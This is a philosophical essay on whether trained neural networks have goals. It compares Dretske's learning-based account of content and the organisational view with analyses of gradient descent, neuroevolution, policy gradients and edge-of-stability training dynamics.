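The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to explain how the content of a thought, meaning what it is about, can affect what an animal does. This is hard to explain. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the words she is singing has no effect on the glass. Similarly, a brain state's electrical and chemical properties can move muscles, and it isn't obvious what the state's meaning could add.

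Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's answer with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state, which we can call R, when red pellets are in view. At first R does not lead to pecking. The bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and eventually pecks whenever it is in state R. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action governed by thought, because three conditions hold:

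- R is correlated with the presence of red pellets.
- The bird has learned to peck when it is in R.
- It learned this partly because R is correlated with red pellets.

Under the third condition, what R indicates helps to explain why R now causes pecking. If R had occurred at random, pecking during R would have brought food no more often than pecking at other times, and R would not have come to cause pecking. Dretske says that once learning has made R a cause of pecking because of the information R carries, R represents red pellets. We could also say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

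Dretske distinguished what triggers a behaviour from what connected that trigger to the behaviour. R's physical properties trigger each peck, just as the soprano's pitch breaks the glass. But R is connected to pecking rather than, say, flying away because R indicates red pellets. This account also allows for mistakes. If someone scatters red gravel, the bird will enter R and peck at the gravel, which is a mistake because R's function is still to indicate pellets.

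However, Dretske's conditions do not require the animal to care about the outcome. A rat can become so used to pressing during a tone that it continues after the food has been devalued. A brain state correlated with the tone came to cause pressing because pressing during the tone brought food. The rat therefore meets all three conditions, and on Dretske's theory its pressing is governed by thought, although it counts as a habit by the devaluation test. A defender of Dretske could accept the test's result and say that the rat has a thought but not a goal, because it can represent that the tone is on without representing what pressing will bring. Butlin thinks the conditions are too easy to meet for another reason, and adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to how an output affects later inputs and rewards.

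In 1991 Dennett asked why it should matter that *learning* made the connection between an inner state and what it causes. Evolution could produce a chick that pecks at red things from birth because, in its ancestors, the same visual state was correlated with food. An engineer could connect a thermostat's sensor to a boiler because the sensor's state is correlated with cold. In both cases, what the inner state indicates explains why it causes what it does.

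Butlin gives two partial answers. The first is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and even plants would count as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have an inner state that correlates with the season. It does seem wrong to say that thought governs the colour of its flowers, but this shows only that we want to exclude the plant and doesn't give a reason for doing so. The second answer is that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it, as a learner does when it adapts to conditions that neither its genes nor its designer anticipated. This does give a reason, but independence comes in degrees, and an animal that learns also depends heavily on what it inherited.

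Dretske's own, more principled answer depends on the difference between explaining a group and explaining an individual. If a choir admits only people who can sing a high C, that rule explains why everyone in the choir can sing the note, but not why any particular member can. Similarly, natural selection explains why the chicks alive today peck at red things: birds that didn't peck at them left fewer chicks. It doesn't explain why a particular chick pecks at them, which depends on its genes and development. But when a bird learns, what R indicates changes that particular bird.

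Dennett could respond that learning often works like the choir at a smaller scale. It keeps some connections in the brain and eliminates others, without explaining why a surviving connection links the neurons it does. But all of these connections belong to one bird, which exists before and after they change, so learning explains a change in the bird in a way that natural selection does not. This is a good reason to think the bird must learn to have reasons of its own, but a less convincing reason to think it must learn for its inner states to have content. The newborn chick's visual state also seems to represent food, even though it was the chick's ancestors that went through the trial and error.

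### Where does the standard of success come from?

Dretske's bird learned to eat red pellets because they tasted good to it. Learning cannot explain all of an animal's preferences, because it requires that some outcomes already count as success or failure. A rat can learn to value a lever because the lever brings sugar, but natural selection had already made the rat fond of sweetness. The devaluation experiments also rely on an unlearned preference, because a rat doesn't need to learn that illness is bad in order to turn against a food that makes it ill.

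Defenders of the organisational view look for the source of these standards in how living things keep themselves going. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that an organism uses energy to maintain and rebuild its own parts, which depend on one another. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs need that blood to maintain themselves, and the heart depends on them in turn. These needs also determine how well a part is working. For example, someone who has barely breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich base purpose on the same kind of mutual dependence, in which an organism's activity helps maintain the conditions for its own existence.

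Unlike the selected-effects theory, this account doesn't require a history of selection. If a creature with a working heart came into existence by chance, its heart would have the function of pumping as soon as the rest of its body depended on the pumping.

Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from organs to behaviour. They compare a single habit to a river that deepens its bed as it flows, because each repetition strengthens the connections and muscles that make the next one easier. A habit can therefore sustain itself, but they say that on its own it "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". Lever pressing that continues after the rat has lost interest in the food seems a good example. They think the animal has standards of its own only when many habits depend on one another, so that each can help or harm the whole network.

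Barandiaran and Rama also set requirements for a particular behaviour to be goal-directed. The animal must start it in relation to a goal, adjust it when something interferes, and end it in a way that depends on the goal, by recognising success, persisting or giving up sensibly. They illustrate these requirements with a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An infant repeatedly finds a toy hidden at place A. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama think the infant has a goal but has failed to coordinate it with a well-practised movement. If they are right, a habit can interfere with a goal without replacing it, much as Butterfill suggested for the rat.

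The view also separates organisms from tools. Nahas calls a knife's derived purpose extrinsic and an organism's purpose intrinsic, because the organism's own activity gives rise to it. The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues apply a similar contrast to computers and conclude that algorithms have no goals of their own. People outside the algorithm decide what it should achieve, and it does not have to achieve anything to continue existing. A rat that stops finding food will die, whereas nothing happens to Dawkins's program if it never reaches its target phrase.

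### Is self-maintenance the right test?

One reply is that an animal's standards also come from outside it. Natural selection gave rats their liking for sugar and their dislike of being ill, much as a programmer gives a learning algorithm its reward. If an outside origin were enough to show that algorithms have no goals, it would show that rats have none either. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a rat's preferences help keep it alive, while an algorithm's reward usually does nothing for the algorithm. This difference is real, but even a rat's preferences don't always match its needs. For example, it will work for saccharin, which has no food value. We could still say that the rat wants the saccharin, and we could check this with the devaluation test.

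Another reply is that self-maintenance is not sufficient for having goals. The heat of a candle flame melts wax and draws it up the wick, which keeps the flame burning, but the flame isn't trying to stay alight. Barandiaran and Rama can exclude the flame because they distinguish living things from simpler systems that maintain a flow of energy. Organisms make their own components and separate themselves from their surroundings, for instance with a membrane. But a single liver cell does both too. A defender of the organisational view can reasonably say that the cell's parts have functions, but the cell doesn't choose between actions according to what they will bring about. That takes something more, which Barandiaran and Rama try to supply with their requirements for behaviour.

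Self-maintenance may not be necessary for having goals either. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, Pacific salmon die soon after swimming upstream to breed, and people sometimes knowingly give up their lives for someone else. A defender can say that the bee helps to maintain its colony, but then the standard is the colony's survival, and we need a reason to call the goal the bee's. The salmon helps to continue its line, but appealing to descent brings back the evolutionary history that the organisational view was meant to do without. For people, Barandiaran and Rama could appeal to the network of habits, since someone may die to protect a way of life. That makes the view more flexible but weakens the link between having goals and keeping a body alive. If a network of habits can set its own standards, we need to know why it has to belong to a living body. Barandiaran and Rama hold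 that the network depends on the body and contributes to its upkeep, which is true of animals but doesn't show that every such network needs a body.

Another difficulty, raised by Nahas, is that this approach helps more with explaining what kind of thing can have purposes than with explaining how particular goals affect behaviour. A rat that has just learned to press a lever and a rat that has long pressed it out of habit both need food and have bodies to maintain. On the organisational view, both therefore have a stake in what happens to them, but we need a devaluation test to find out which one is pressing to get the pellet.

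## Is gradient descent a form of trial and error?

Unlike trial and error, gradient descent calculates which way is downhill before it moves, so it never has a failed variant to discard. But if a trial-and-error program makes small enough random changes to a network's parameters and rejects the bad ones, it will move the parameters, on average, along the same path as gradient descent.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) derived an equivalence between gradient descent with added noise and a simple form of neuroevolution, which trains a network by mutating and testing it. The equivalence holds when the mutations are small enough. They adapted a 1990s result about two ways to simulate a moving particle. One makes small random moves and accepts or rejects each, while the other pushes the particle downhill and adds random jolts.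 With small enough moves, the two give the same behaviour. To apply this result to a network, the particle's position is replaced by the network's parameters and its height by the loss.

### Why random changes follow the slope

The program works on a single copy of a network. In each round, it adds a random amount to every parameter, taken from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. It then accepts the mutation with a probability that depends on the change in the loss:

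probability of accepting = min(1, e^(−β × change in loss))

The program always accepts a change that lowers the loss or leaves it the same. It may also accept a change that raises the loss, but this is less likely when the rise is bigger or β is larger. When β is infinite, the program rejects every change that raises the loss.

The infinite case is the easiest to work out. Suppose there is one parameter, the loss falls to the right, and σ is so small that the curve is practically straight over the length of one mutation. Half of the mutations go left. The program rejects these, so the parameter moves by 0. The other half go right, and the program accepts them. Their average size is about 0.8σ, because that is the average size of a normal random amount when we ignore its sign. The average movement per try is therefore:

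½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8σ = 0.4σ

The exact figure is σ/√(2π), so with σ = 0.01 the parameter moves about 0.004 per try on average. Steepness makes no difference, because half of the tries go downhill either way. Ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. On the loss (*w* − 3)², its step from *w* = 0 is three times as long as its step from *w* = 2. The strict rule therefore matches a version of gradient descent that divides the gradient by its length and moves the same distance each time.

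With many parameters, only the part of a mutation that lies along the slope determines whether the loss rises or falls. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the average step is again 0.4σ straight downhill. The sideways parts average to zero because for every mutation that shifts the parameters to one side, an equally likely one shifts them to the other side and has the same effect on the loss.

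If β is finite, the program also accepts some uphill moves. Let the slope be *g*. An uphill move of size *x* raises the loss by *gx*, and the program rejects it with a probability of about β*gx*, provided that this is small. If the program accepted every uphill move, they would exactly cancel the downhill ones. Each rejection removes an uphill movement of *x*, so on average the rejections remove β*gx* × *x*. The average of *x*² is σ², and half of the mutations go uphill, which gives:

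average step = −(βσ²/2) × gradient

This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. All of the descent comes from the uphill moves that the program rejects.

For example, suppose σ = 0.01 and β = 1, and *w* starts at 0 on the same loss. The learning rate is 0.00005 and the gradient is −6, so *w* moves towards 3 by about 0.0003 per try on average. A typical mutation in the wrong direction raises the loss by about 0.05, and the program accepts about 95 per cent of such mutations, so a single run wanders a good deal. After 1,100 tries, the average drift has moved *w* by about 0.3, and the random wandering has typically moved it by about as much in either direction.

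### How close is the match?

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 30 hidden units and 90 parameters, which had to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave. They trained it once by gradient descent and 1,000 times by the strict rule, with mutations of about 0.0000025 and ten tries for each gradient step. After a million gradient steps, the parameters from the individual runs were scattered around the gradient descent values. Their averages were close to those values, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the gradient descent network.

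They also tried a finite β of 1,000 on a network with 256 hidden units. Individual runs looked little like the path of gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs did follow that path, but less precisely than under the strict rule.

The match requires small mutations. With larger ones, the networks still learned, but along a different path, and Whitelam and colleagues note that large enough mutations can prevent any learning in a reasonable time. In the one-parameter example, at *w* = 2.9 with σ = 0.5, the formula predicts an average step of 0.2 towards 3, but the real average is about 0.015, because most mutations in the right direction overshoot so far that the loss rises.

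Smaller mutations make a single run look like gradient descent under the strict rule, because the scatter shrinks along with σ, but not with a finite β. In that case, smaller mutations need more tries to cover the same distance, so the total wandering stays the same. In the example with β = 1, *w* wanders by about a third of a unit in the time it takes to drift a third of a unit, whatever σ is. If the program continues, *w* never settles at 3 but keeps straying from it by about 0.7. This wandering matters when the loss has several valleys. If half of the runs end in one valley and half in another, their average may lie on the ridge between them, where gradient descent would be unlikely to stop.

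The proof also covers only a single network that mutates by itself. Many evolutionary programs use a population whose members exchange parameters, or they change how the network's units connect. Whitelam and colleagues say these more complicated methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### The cost of guessing

The average step of 0.4σ doesn't directly depend on the number of parameters, but σ usually has to shrink as the network grows, so guessing takes more steps in a large network than in a small one. A random change to *N* parameters has a total length of about σ√*N*, and only about σ of that lies along the slope. The rest is sideways movement, which raises the loss wherever the loss curves upwards.

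In a version of (*w* − 3)² with *N* parameters, each with its own target value, the number of tries that mutation needs grows in proportion to *N*. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, or *r*², where *r* is the distance to the point where every parameter is right. A movement of σ straight towards that point reduces *r*² by about 2*r*σ, while the sideways movement adds about *N*σ². A typical mutation in the right direction therefore helps only if σ is less than about 2*r*/*N*. The best value of σ is about 1.2*r*/*N*. A little over a quarter of mutations then succeed, and each try reduces the distance by an average of 0.2*r*/*N*, so halving the distance takes about 3.4*N* tries. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 removes a fifth of the distance each step, however many parameters there are.

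| Parameters | Tries needed to halve the distance, strict rule | Gradient steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 340 | 4 |
| 10,000 | about 34,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3.4 million | 4 |

A gradient step takes only a few times as much computation as a try, which calculates the neural network's loss once. The program can calculate the whole gradient this efficiently because it works backwards through the layers and reuses most of its results.

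The important number is how many directions the loss curves in, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Sideways movement does little harm in directions where the loss is almost flat. This may help explain why Qiu and colleagues could improve a model with billions of parameters using only 30 noisy copies per round.

### Different causes of the same path

Two processes can follow the same average path for different reasons, which we can find by interfering with each one. If we set σ to 0, the mutating program stops because random changes are its only source of movement, while gradient descent doesn't need randomness. If we make the mutating program's test accept every change, the parameters wander with no overall direction. Gradient descent has no such test, so with a learning rate of 1.1 it moved *w* from 0 to 6.6, where the loss was higher than at the start, and continued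 from there, whereas the strict rule would have returned *w* to 0.

We could also replace the loss with a count of wrong answers. A tiny change to a parameter usually leaves that count the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent stays where it is. A mutating program can still improve if its mutations are large enough to change some answers.

The equivalence has different consequences for different accounts of goal-directedness. If persistence and plasticity are all that matter, as McShea's behavioural signs suggest, then a program that mutates in very small steps and one that follows the gradient are goal-directed to nearly the same degree, if they are goal-directed at all. Historical accounts can still distinguish them. Under the strict rule, a parameter has its present value because the program tried that value and the loss did not rise. Gradient descent moved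 *w* from 0 to 0.6 solely because of the slope at 0, without first checking the loss at 0.6.

Whitelam and colleagues showed that trial and error can do what gradient descent does, but not that gradient descent works by trial and error.

### When does natural selection follow a gradient?

*Genes did misalignment first*, an essay comparing evolution with neural network training, reports that Oly Sourbut has set out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent.

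A single-celled organism might split into an exact copy and a mutant, only one of which will have descendants in the long run. The fitter the mutant is relative to the copy, the more likely it is to be the one that does. If the genome is a list of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, and mutations are equally likely in every direction, sideways mutations cancel as they did for the network, and the average winning mutation points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The argument can also cover a larger population that mixes its genes, as long as every mutation is tiny, fitness doesn't depend on what the rest of the population is like, and each mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or disappears.

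The essay says the equivalence means that "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs", which is too strong. Only the average direction is the same, while the step lengths and the pattern of random noise can differ. The agreement is also less surprising than it may seem. If a process responds only to small local differences in a score, and its variation favours no direction, then only the gradient can give its average movement a direction. Many processes that have little else in common would therefore match gradient descent in this way.

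Real evolution departs from these conditions. DNA changes by whole letters rather than by tiny amounts, and some mutations are much more likely than others. More importantly, fitness often depends on the rest of the population, which is why average fitness fell as defectors replaced cooperators. Gradient descent, by contrast, never increases a fixed loss if the learning rate is small enough.

In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) questions whether the two are counterparts. Natural selection shaped the layout of the brain and the rules by which its connections change during life. Gradient descent is itself a rule for changing connections, and engineers choose it along with the layout of the network. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to an animal's learning, while evolution corresponds more closely to the engineers' search for good layouts and learning rules.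 The mathematics works for any list of numbers, so it is compatible with this view. But someone who uses evolution to predict what training will produce needs a reason to compare a network's parameters with genes rather than with the connections in one animal's brain.

### Does the variation have to be blind?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say the crucial difference between training and natural selection is that mutations are random, while training adjusts a network's parameters towards lower loss. They don't think this matters for teleosemantics, the view that what an internal state represents depends on its function. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

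That reason works better for training than for natural selection, which has no written target and can reduce average fitness. But there is another reason to think that functions don't require blind variation. Suppose that cold weather made mutations for thick coats more common in hares. The variation would not be blind, but hares with thick coats would still survive more often because their coats kept them warm. This testing would partly explain why thick coats became common, so keeping warm would still be their function.

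Gradient descent differs from these hares because it doesn't test a variation after making it. Goldstein and Levinstein write that training is more likely to retain arrangements of parameters that reduce error, just as useful biological traits are more likely to persist. This accurately describes the strict mutation rule, but gradient descent replaces every arrangement at the next step, good or bad, unless the gradient is exactly zero. Under Principia Cybernetica's definition, trial and error can use foreknowledge as long as the bad trials are eliminated. Directed steps therefore don't disqualify gradient descent, but it still fails to qualify because it eliminates nothing.

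Bacteria that tumble into a new direction when food becomes scarcer are a useful intermediate case. One reply to CuriousApe11 suggests them as a better biological analogue of gradient descent than evolution. Each new direction is random, and the bacterium doesn't swim back after going the wrong way, but on average it moves towards food because it abandons bad directions sooner than good ones. So a process can follow a gradient by trial and error without undoing failed tries, as long as bad tries have less influence than good ones.

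Whether variation is blind also depends on what counts as success. A gradient step uses information about whether the loss will fall nearby, but it has no information about where the deepest valley is. On the wavy curve from Dive into Deep Learning, you could not tell from the slope at the starting point which learning rate would lead to the deep valley. A designer who tries several rates and keeps the best result is using trial and error, with whole training runs as the variants, even though each run is gradient descent.

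### Populations, copies and what the program keeps

The strict rule and gradient descent both work on one network, so having a population doesn't separate the two methods. Reproduction doesn't separate them either. Arthur illustrates this with a lottery ticket whose wrong numbers someone keeps changing until they match the winning ones. The search is the same whether that person writes the numbers on a new ticket each time or corrects the old one.

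George Price's very general definition of selection doesn't require reproduction, so it might seem to include gradient descent. Fernando and colleagues give his equation, which divides any change in an average trait into two parts. In words:

average fitness × change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change in each item's own trait)

"Fitness" can mean how much of an item remains afterwards. The covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with higher fitness, so it captures selection. The other part covers changes to the items themselves, and Fernando and colleagues include changes imposed by outside instruction.

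When a mutating program compares *w* = 0 with *w* = 0.5 and keeps 0.5, the average goes from 0.25 to 0.5. The change comes entirely from the covariance, because one version survives and the other doesn't. When gradient descent moves *w* from 0 to 0.6, there is only one item, so the covariance is zero and the whole change falls under instruction. Counting 0 and 0.6 as two items, of which only the second survives, would make this selection for being new rather than for having a low loss, because gradient descent would keep the second even if its loss were higher, as it did at 6.6.

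Trial and error doesn't have to keep any particular thing, such as a gene, a habit or a list of numbers. Evolution strategies keep none of the copies they test, but they still count as trial and error in an ordinary sense because copies that score well have more influence on the result.

### Can training be cumulative selection?

Arthur includes gradient descent by using a broader category, cumulative selection, which needs neither a population nor reproduction. It has three conditions:

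- **Variation:** the system's features vary randomly over time.
- **Differential persistence:** some states of the system last longer than others.
- **Memory:** how long the present state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

A system that meets these conditions soon leaves states that don't last and spends longer in those that do. Natural selection is one example, in which the system is a population. A search that starts over with every guess fails the memory condition. Waves that wear away soft rocks fail the variation condition, because they sort existing rocks without producing new kinds. Arthur's conditions therefore exclude the beach rocks that were a difficulty for Garson, without requiring rocks or synapses to form a population.

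Arthur applies the conditions to stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in practice, which calculates the gradient at each step from a random sample of the training data. The random sampling provides variation, and the small steps provide memory. States with a high loss tend to have steep gradients, so the parameters leave them quickly and change slowly near the best state. In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.1, *w* moves 0.6 in its first step from 0 but only about 0.06 in a step from 2.68.

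Persistent states do not always have low loss. A network may stay for a long time in a broad, flat region where the loss is high but the gradient is almost zero. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer, so being stuck would count as an adaptation. If the loss has the same slope everywhere except at its minimum, the parameters leave a bad state no faster than a slightly better one, and the condition of differential persistence holds only at the minimum.

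Arthur also considers the objection that variation in stochastic gradient descent is not completely random, because the gradient biases it. He replies that allowing biased searches does little harm, and compares them to selective breeding, which meets the usual conditions for evolution even though we don't call it natural selection. The comparison is not very close, because a farmer who breeds from the best sheepdogs chooses the parents but doesn't make useful mutations more likely. Gradient descent is more like calculating which gene to edit and then editing it.

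The randomness also has a different role. If the program uses all the training data at every step, the random variation disappears and Arthur's conditions no longer apply, but the loss still falls for the same reason as before. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic's *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* credits noise from sampling with helping training find solutions that are good enough for the whole dataset. But the program doesn't compare the results of different samples and keep the best. Arthur offers the case mainly to stimulate ideas, and it is more useful for suggesting what evolution and training have in common than for showing that training is trial and error.

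### Trial and error that uses gradients

Some kinds of training do use trial and error. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model tries actions, and a policy-gradient method uses a gradient to adjust its policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action) so that rewarded actions become more probable.

Suppose a program can press a lever, which earns a reward of 1, or a button, which earns nothing. It has one parameter, θ, and presses the lever with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each action, it makes this change:

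new θ = old θ + learning rate × reward × slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability

For the lever, that slope is 1 − *p*. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1, *p* starts at 50 per cent, and three presses of the lever raise it to 62, then 71, then 76 per cent. Pressing the button changes nothing, because the reward is 0. The program therefore follows the law of effect.

On average, the program also follows the gradient of expected reward. It presses the lever with probability *p*, and each press raises θ by 1 − *p*, so the average change in θ is *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is *p*, which rises with θ at the same rate, *p*(1 − *p*).

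The gradient in each step shows how to change θ to make the chosen action more probable, but it contains no information about which action is rewarded. The program has to act to get that information. The reward can come from a food dispenser, a human rater or a test of whether some code runs, and the program doesn't need a description of how any of them work.

In supervised learning, the training program already has the right answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that receives the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its last word, "way". Training raises the probability of "way" whether or not the model would ever have produced it. A chatbot usually then goes through further training based on ratings from people or other AI systems. When the ratings are of the model's own responses, this stage is trial and error in the ordinary sense, even though each change to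 the parameters is a gradient step.

The difference is clearest when the program rarely tries the right action. Suppose it has learned to press the lever 999 times in 1,000, and someone then rewires the box so that only the button gives a reward. Each press of the lever now gives no reward and leaves θ unchanged, so the program will need about 1,000 tries, on average, before it presses the button and can learn from the result. A supervised program given "button" as the right answer starts to change at its first step.

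Fernando and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning formally matches the dynamics of selection. Like an animal's lever pressing, reinforcement learning is selection in Price's sense but not in Maynard Smith's. The variants are the actions, and their probabilities are the amounts that change. The parameters still move in a calculated direction, and the program doesn't test a new value of θ before adopting it.

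## Is gradient descent on a fixed loss aimed at low loss?

Gradient descent can bring the loss down without testing its steps. Suppose the training program takes smaller and more frequent steps, until the parameters slide smoothly instead of jumping. With a learning rate of α, each parameter then has a velocity of −α × gradient, and the loss changes at this rate:

rate of change of loss = gradient × velocity = −α × gradient²

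With many parameters, gradient² is the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries. A square is never negative, so the loss never rises, and it keeps falling until every entry is zero. Small discrete steps approximate this. For the loss (*w* − 3)² with a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a drop of 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 for the first step from *w* = 0. The actual drop is 3.24 because the slope flattens along the way.

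Gradient descent that can only lower the loss obeys the same equation as a marble sliding to the bottom of a bowl of honey. The honey resists so strongly that the marble has almost no momentum, so its velocity depends only on the force at its present position. The velocity is −(1/*c*) × the slope of the marble's energy, where *c* measures how thick the honey is, and the energy falls at a rate of slope² / *c*. Whitelam and colleagues identify simple gradient descent with this kind of heavily damped motion, without random jolts. An account of goal-directedness that considers only the path must therefore treat the marble and the parameters alike, so if it counts gradient descent as aimed at low loss, it must also count the marble as aimed at low energy.

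### What does training have that the marble lacks?

Training differs from the marble in the bowl in one way: the training program calculates an error. In the one-parameter example, the gradient is twice the gap between *w* and 3, so the distance from the target controls the next change, as the 1943 definition of teleological behaviour requires. The force on the marble also grows with its distance from the centre, but no separate part of the bowl calculates that force. In training, the calculation is a separate part and can go wrong. If a programmer leaves out a minus sign, *w* moves away from 3 even though the loss function is unchanged. Training resembles Nagel's engine governor in this respect.

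That is a real difference in construction, but the program responds to the slope of the loss and never checks whether the loss is low. Adding 100 to the loss would leave every gradient, and therefore every step, unchanged.

Another difference is that somebody chose the loss for its results, but people choose slopes for their results too. A builder slopes a shower floor towards the drain so that the water will run there. That gives the slope a purpose, but it doesn't change how water flows, and we don't conclude that the water is trying to reach the drain.

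Training also responds when the right answers change. If the label in the example changes from 3 to 5, the loss becomes (*w* − 5)² and *w* moves to 5 instead. Yet tilting the marble's bowl does exactly the same thing. Suppose the marble's energy at position *x* is (*x* − 3)², and a tilt subtracts 4*x* from it:

(*x* − 3)² − 4*x* = (*x* − 5)² − 16

The −16 doesn't affect the slope, so tilting the bowl moves the marble just as changing the label moves *w*. Training and the marble are both easy to redirect, so that property doesn't distinguish them.

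### Where does training end up?

The formula for the falling loss guarantees that the loss goes down, but not that it ends up low. Training can stop wherever the gradient is zero, including the shallow valley on Dive into Deep Learning's wavy curve. It also slows down where the curve is nearly flat, however high the loss is. If the gradient is only 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.00001 per step, so a fall of 1 would take 100,000 steps at that slope.

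When many solutions are equally good, low loss does not explain which one training reaches. Suppose the loss is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 3)², which is zero whenever the two parameters add up to 3. The gradient is the same for both parameters, so they always change by the same amount. They end at 1.5 and 1.5 if they start at 0 and 0, and at 2.5 and 0.5 if they start at 2 and 0. Gradient descent finds the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point, although nothing in the loss favours nearness. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias. Large networks usually have many settings that fit their training data, and these can give different answers to new questions. The bias can therefore matter more to the designer than the last small reduction in loss.

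Early stopping raises a similar difficulty. A network can reduce its training loss by fitting chance features of its training examples, which makes it worse on new ones. Designers therefore often test it on examples they have set aside, stop training when the score gets worse, and go back to the version that scored best. This adds a small amount of trial and error, because the program keeps the version that tests best and discards the others. It also shows that the designer ultimately wants the network to do well on new examples, even if its training loss is higher than it could be.

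### When the loss goes up

The comparison with the marble also depends on small steps. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that ordinary learning rates are usually too large for the comparison to hold. They calculated each gradient from all the training data, so random sampling caused none of the behaviour they saw. Throughout training, they measured the sharpness, which is how quickly the slope changes in the direction where the loss curves most.

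The loss (*w* − 3)² has a sharpness of 2 everywhere. On a bowl-shaped loss like this one, gradient descent overshoots by more each step if the sharpness is greater than 2 divided by the learning rate. That is why a learning rate above 1 sent *w* further and further from 3.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 small photographs at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose until it crossed 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth, and about 215 steps later the loss shot up. After that, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated in the short run but kept falling in the long run. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. A much smaller learning rate can avoid this regime, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

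A loss with two parameters shows how such swings can end by themselves. Let the loss be (*u* × *v* − 3)², so that any pair whose product is 3 has zero loss. At such a pair, the sharpness is 2(*u*² + *v*²), which is 20 when *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, but only 12 when *u* and *v* are equal. With a learning rate of 0.12, the threshold is about 16.7, so gradient descent cannot settle at 1 and 3. When it starts very close to that pair, it moves as follows.

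| Step | *u* | *v* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 3.05 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 3.13 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 2.32 | 4.69 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 2.36 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 1.28 | 2.25 | 0.01 |

It settles near *u* = 1.32 and *v* = 2.28, where the sharpness is about 14. With a learning rate of 0.05, the threshold is 40. A run at that rate from the same start settles near *u* = 0.97 and *v* = 3.09, where the sharpness is about 21. Both solutions have zero loss, but the loss in the faster run rose more than 400-fold before the run settled.

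Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the swings don't keep growing. When the parameters bounce between the sides of a narrow valley, the pushes from the two sides cancel, except for a small part that points to where the valley is wider:

average gradient ≈ gradient at the midpoint + ½ × average squared swing × gradient of the sharpness

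Larger swings therefore push the parameters harder towards lower sharpness, which makes the swings shrink. In most networks the sharpness then tends to rise again, for reasons nobody has fully explained, and the cycle repeats. If we smooth out the swings, the parameters follow the part of the downhill direction that doesn't raise the sharpness. The loss falls steadily along this smoothed path, so it's still fair to say that the loss goes down over long periods of training.

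At the edge of stability, training keeps returning to a sharpness of 2 / learning rate as well as to low loss. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues let a network reach the edge at a learning rate of 0.01, then cut the rate by a third, which raised the sharpness threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb and stopped only when training was back at the edge, where negative feedback holds it. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, training at the edge is directed at this sharpness at least as clearly as it is directed at low loss. Yet no designer writes this value into the loss, and few would call it a goal. This is a strong reason to doubt that persistence, even together with feedback, is enough for goal-directedness.

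Later work shows where the marble remains a good model. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same small network with ten versions of gradient descent at learning rates from 0.0000001 upwards. After they adjusted for the methods' different step scales, the runs at low rates overlapped almost perfectly and followed the smooth path. But at the lowest rates the loss fell only slightly, even after 200,000 steps. At medium rates it fell much faster, and the paths still largely agreed. The methods differed clearly only near the edge of stability.

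A smooth equation can also describe more than the marble's motion. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents one that reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then settles. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the ordinary gradient descent step from a quite different function, defined on pairs of successive parameter settings. So the fact that a process's steps can be derived from a function is weak evidence that the process is aimed at a low value of that function.

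### Why it matters that the loss is fixed

A fixed loss lets us compare any two moments in training by the same standard, which we couldn't do for the population of cooperators and defectors. If the loss is lower after 900 steps than after 100, the network has improved by that standard.

Even in ordinary training, the loss is only partly fixed. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) emphasises that in stochastic gradient descent, each random batch of examples gives a slightly different loss. This alone can make the loss go up and down. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that a version of sharpness measured on the batches still rises to about 2 / learning rate and stays there. But the average loss over all the training examples is fixed, so we can judge the whole run by it.

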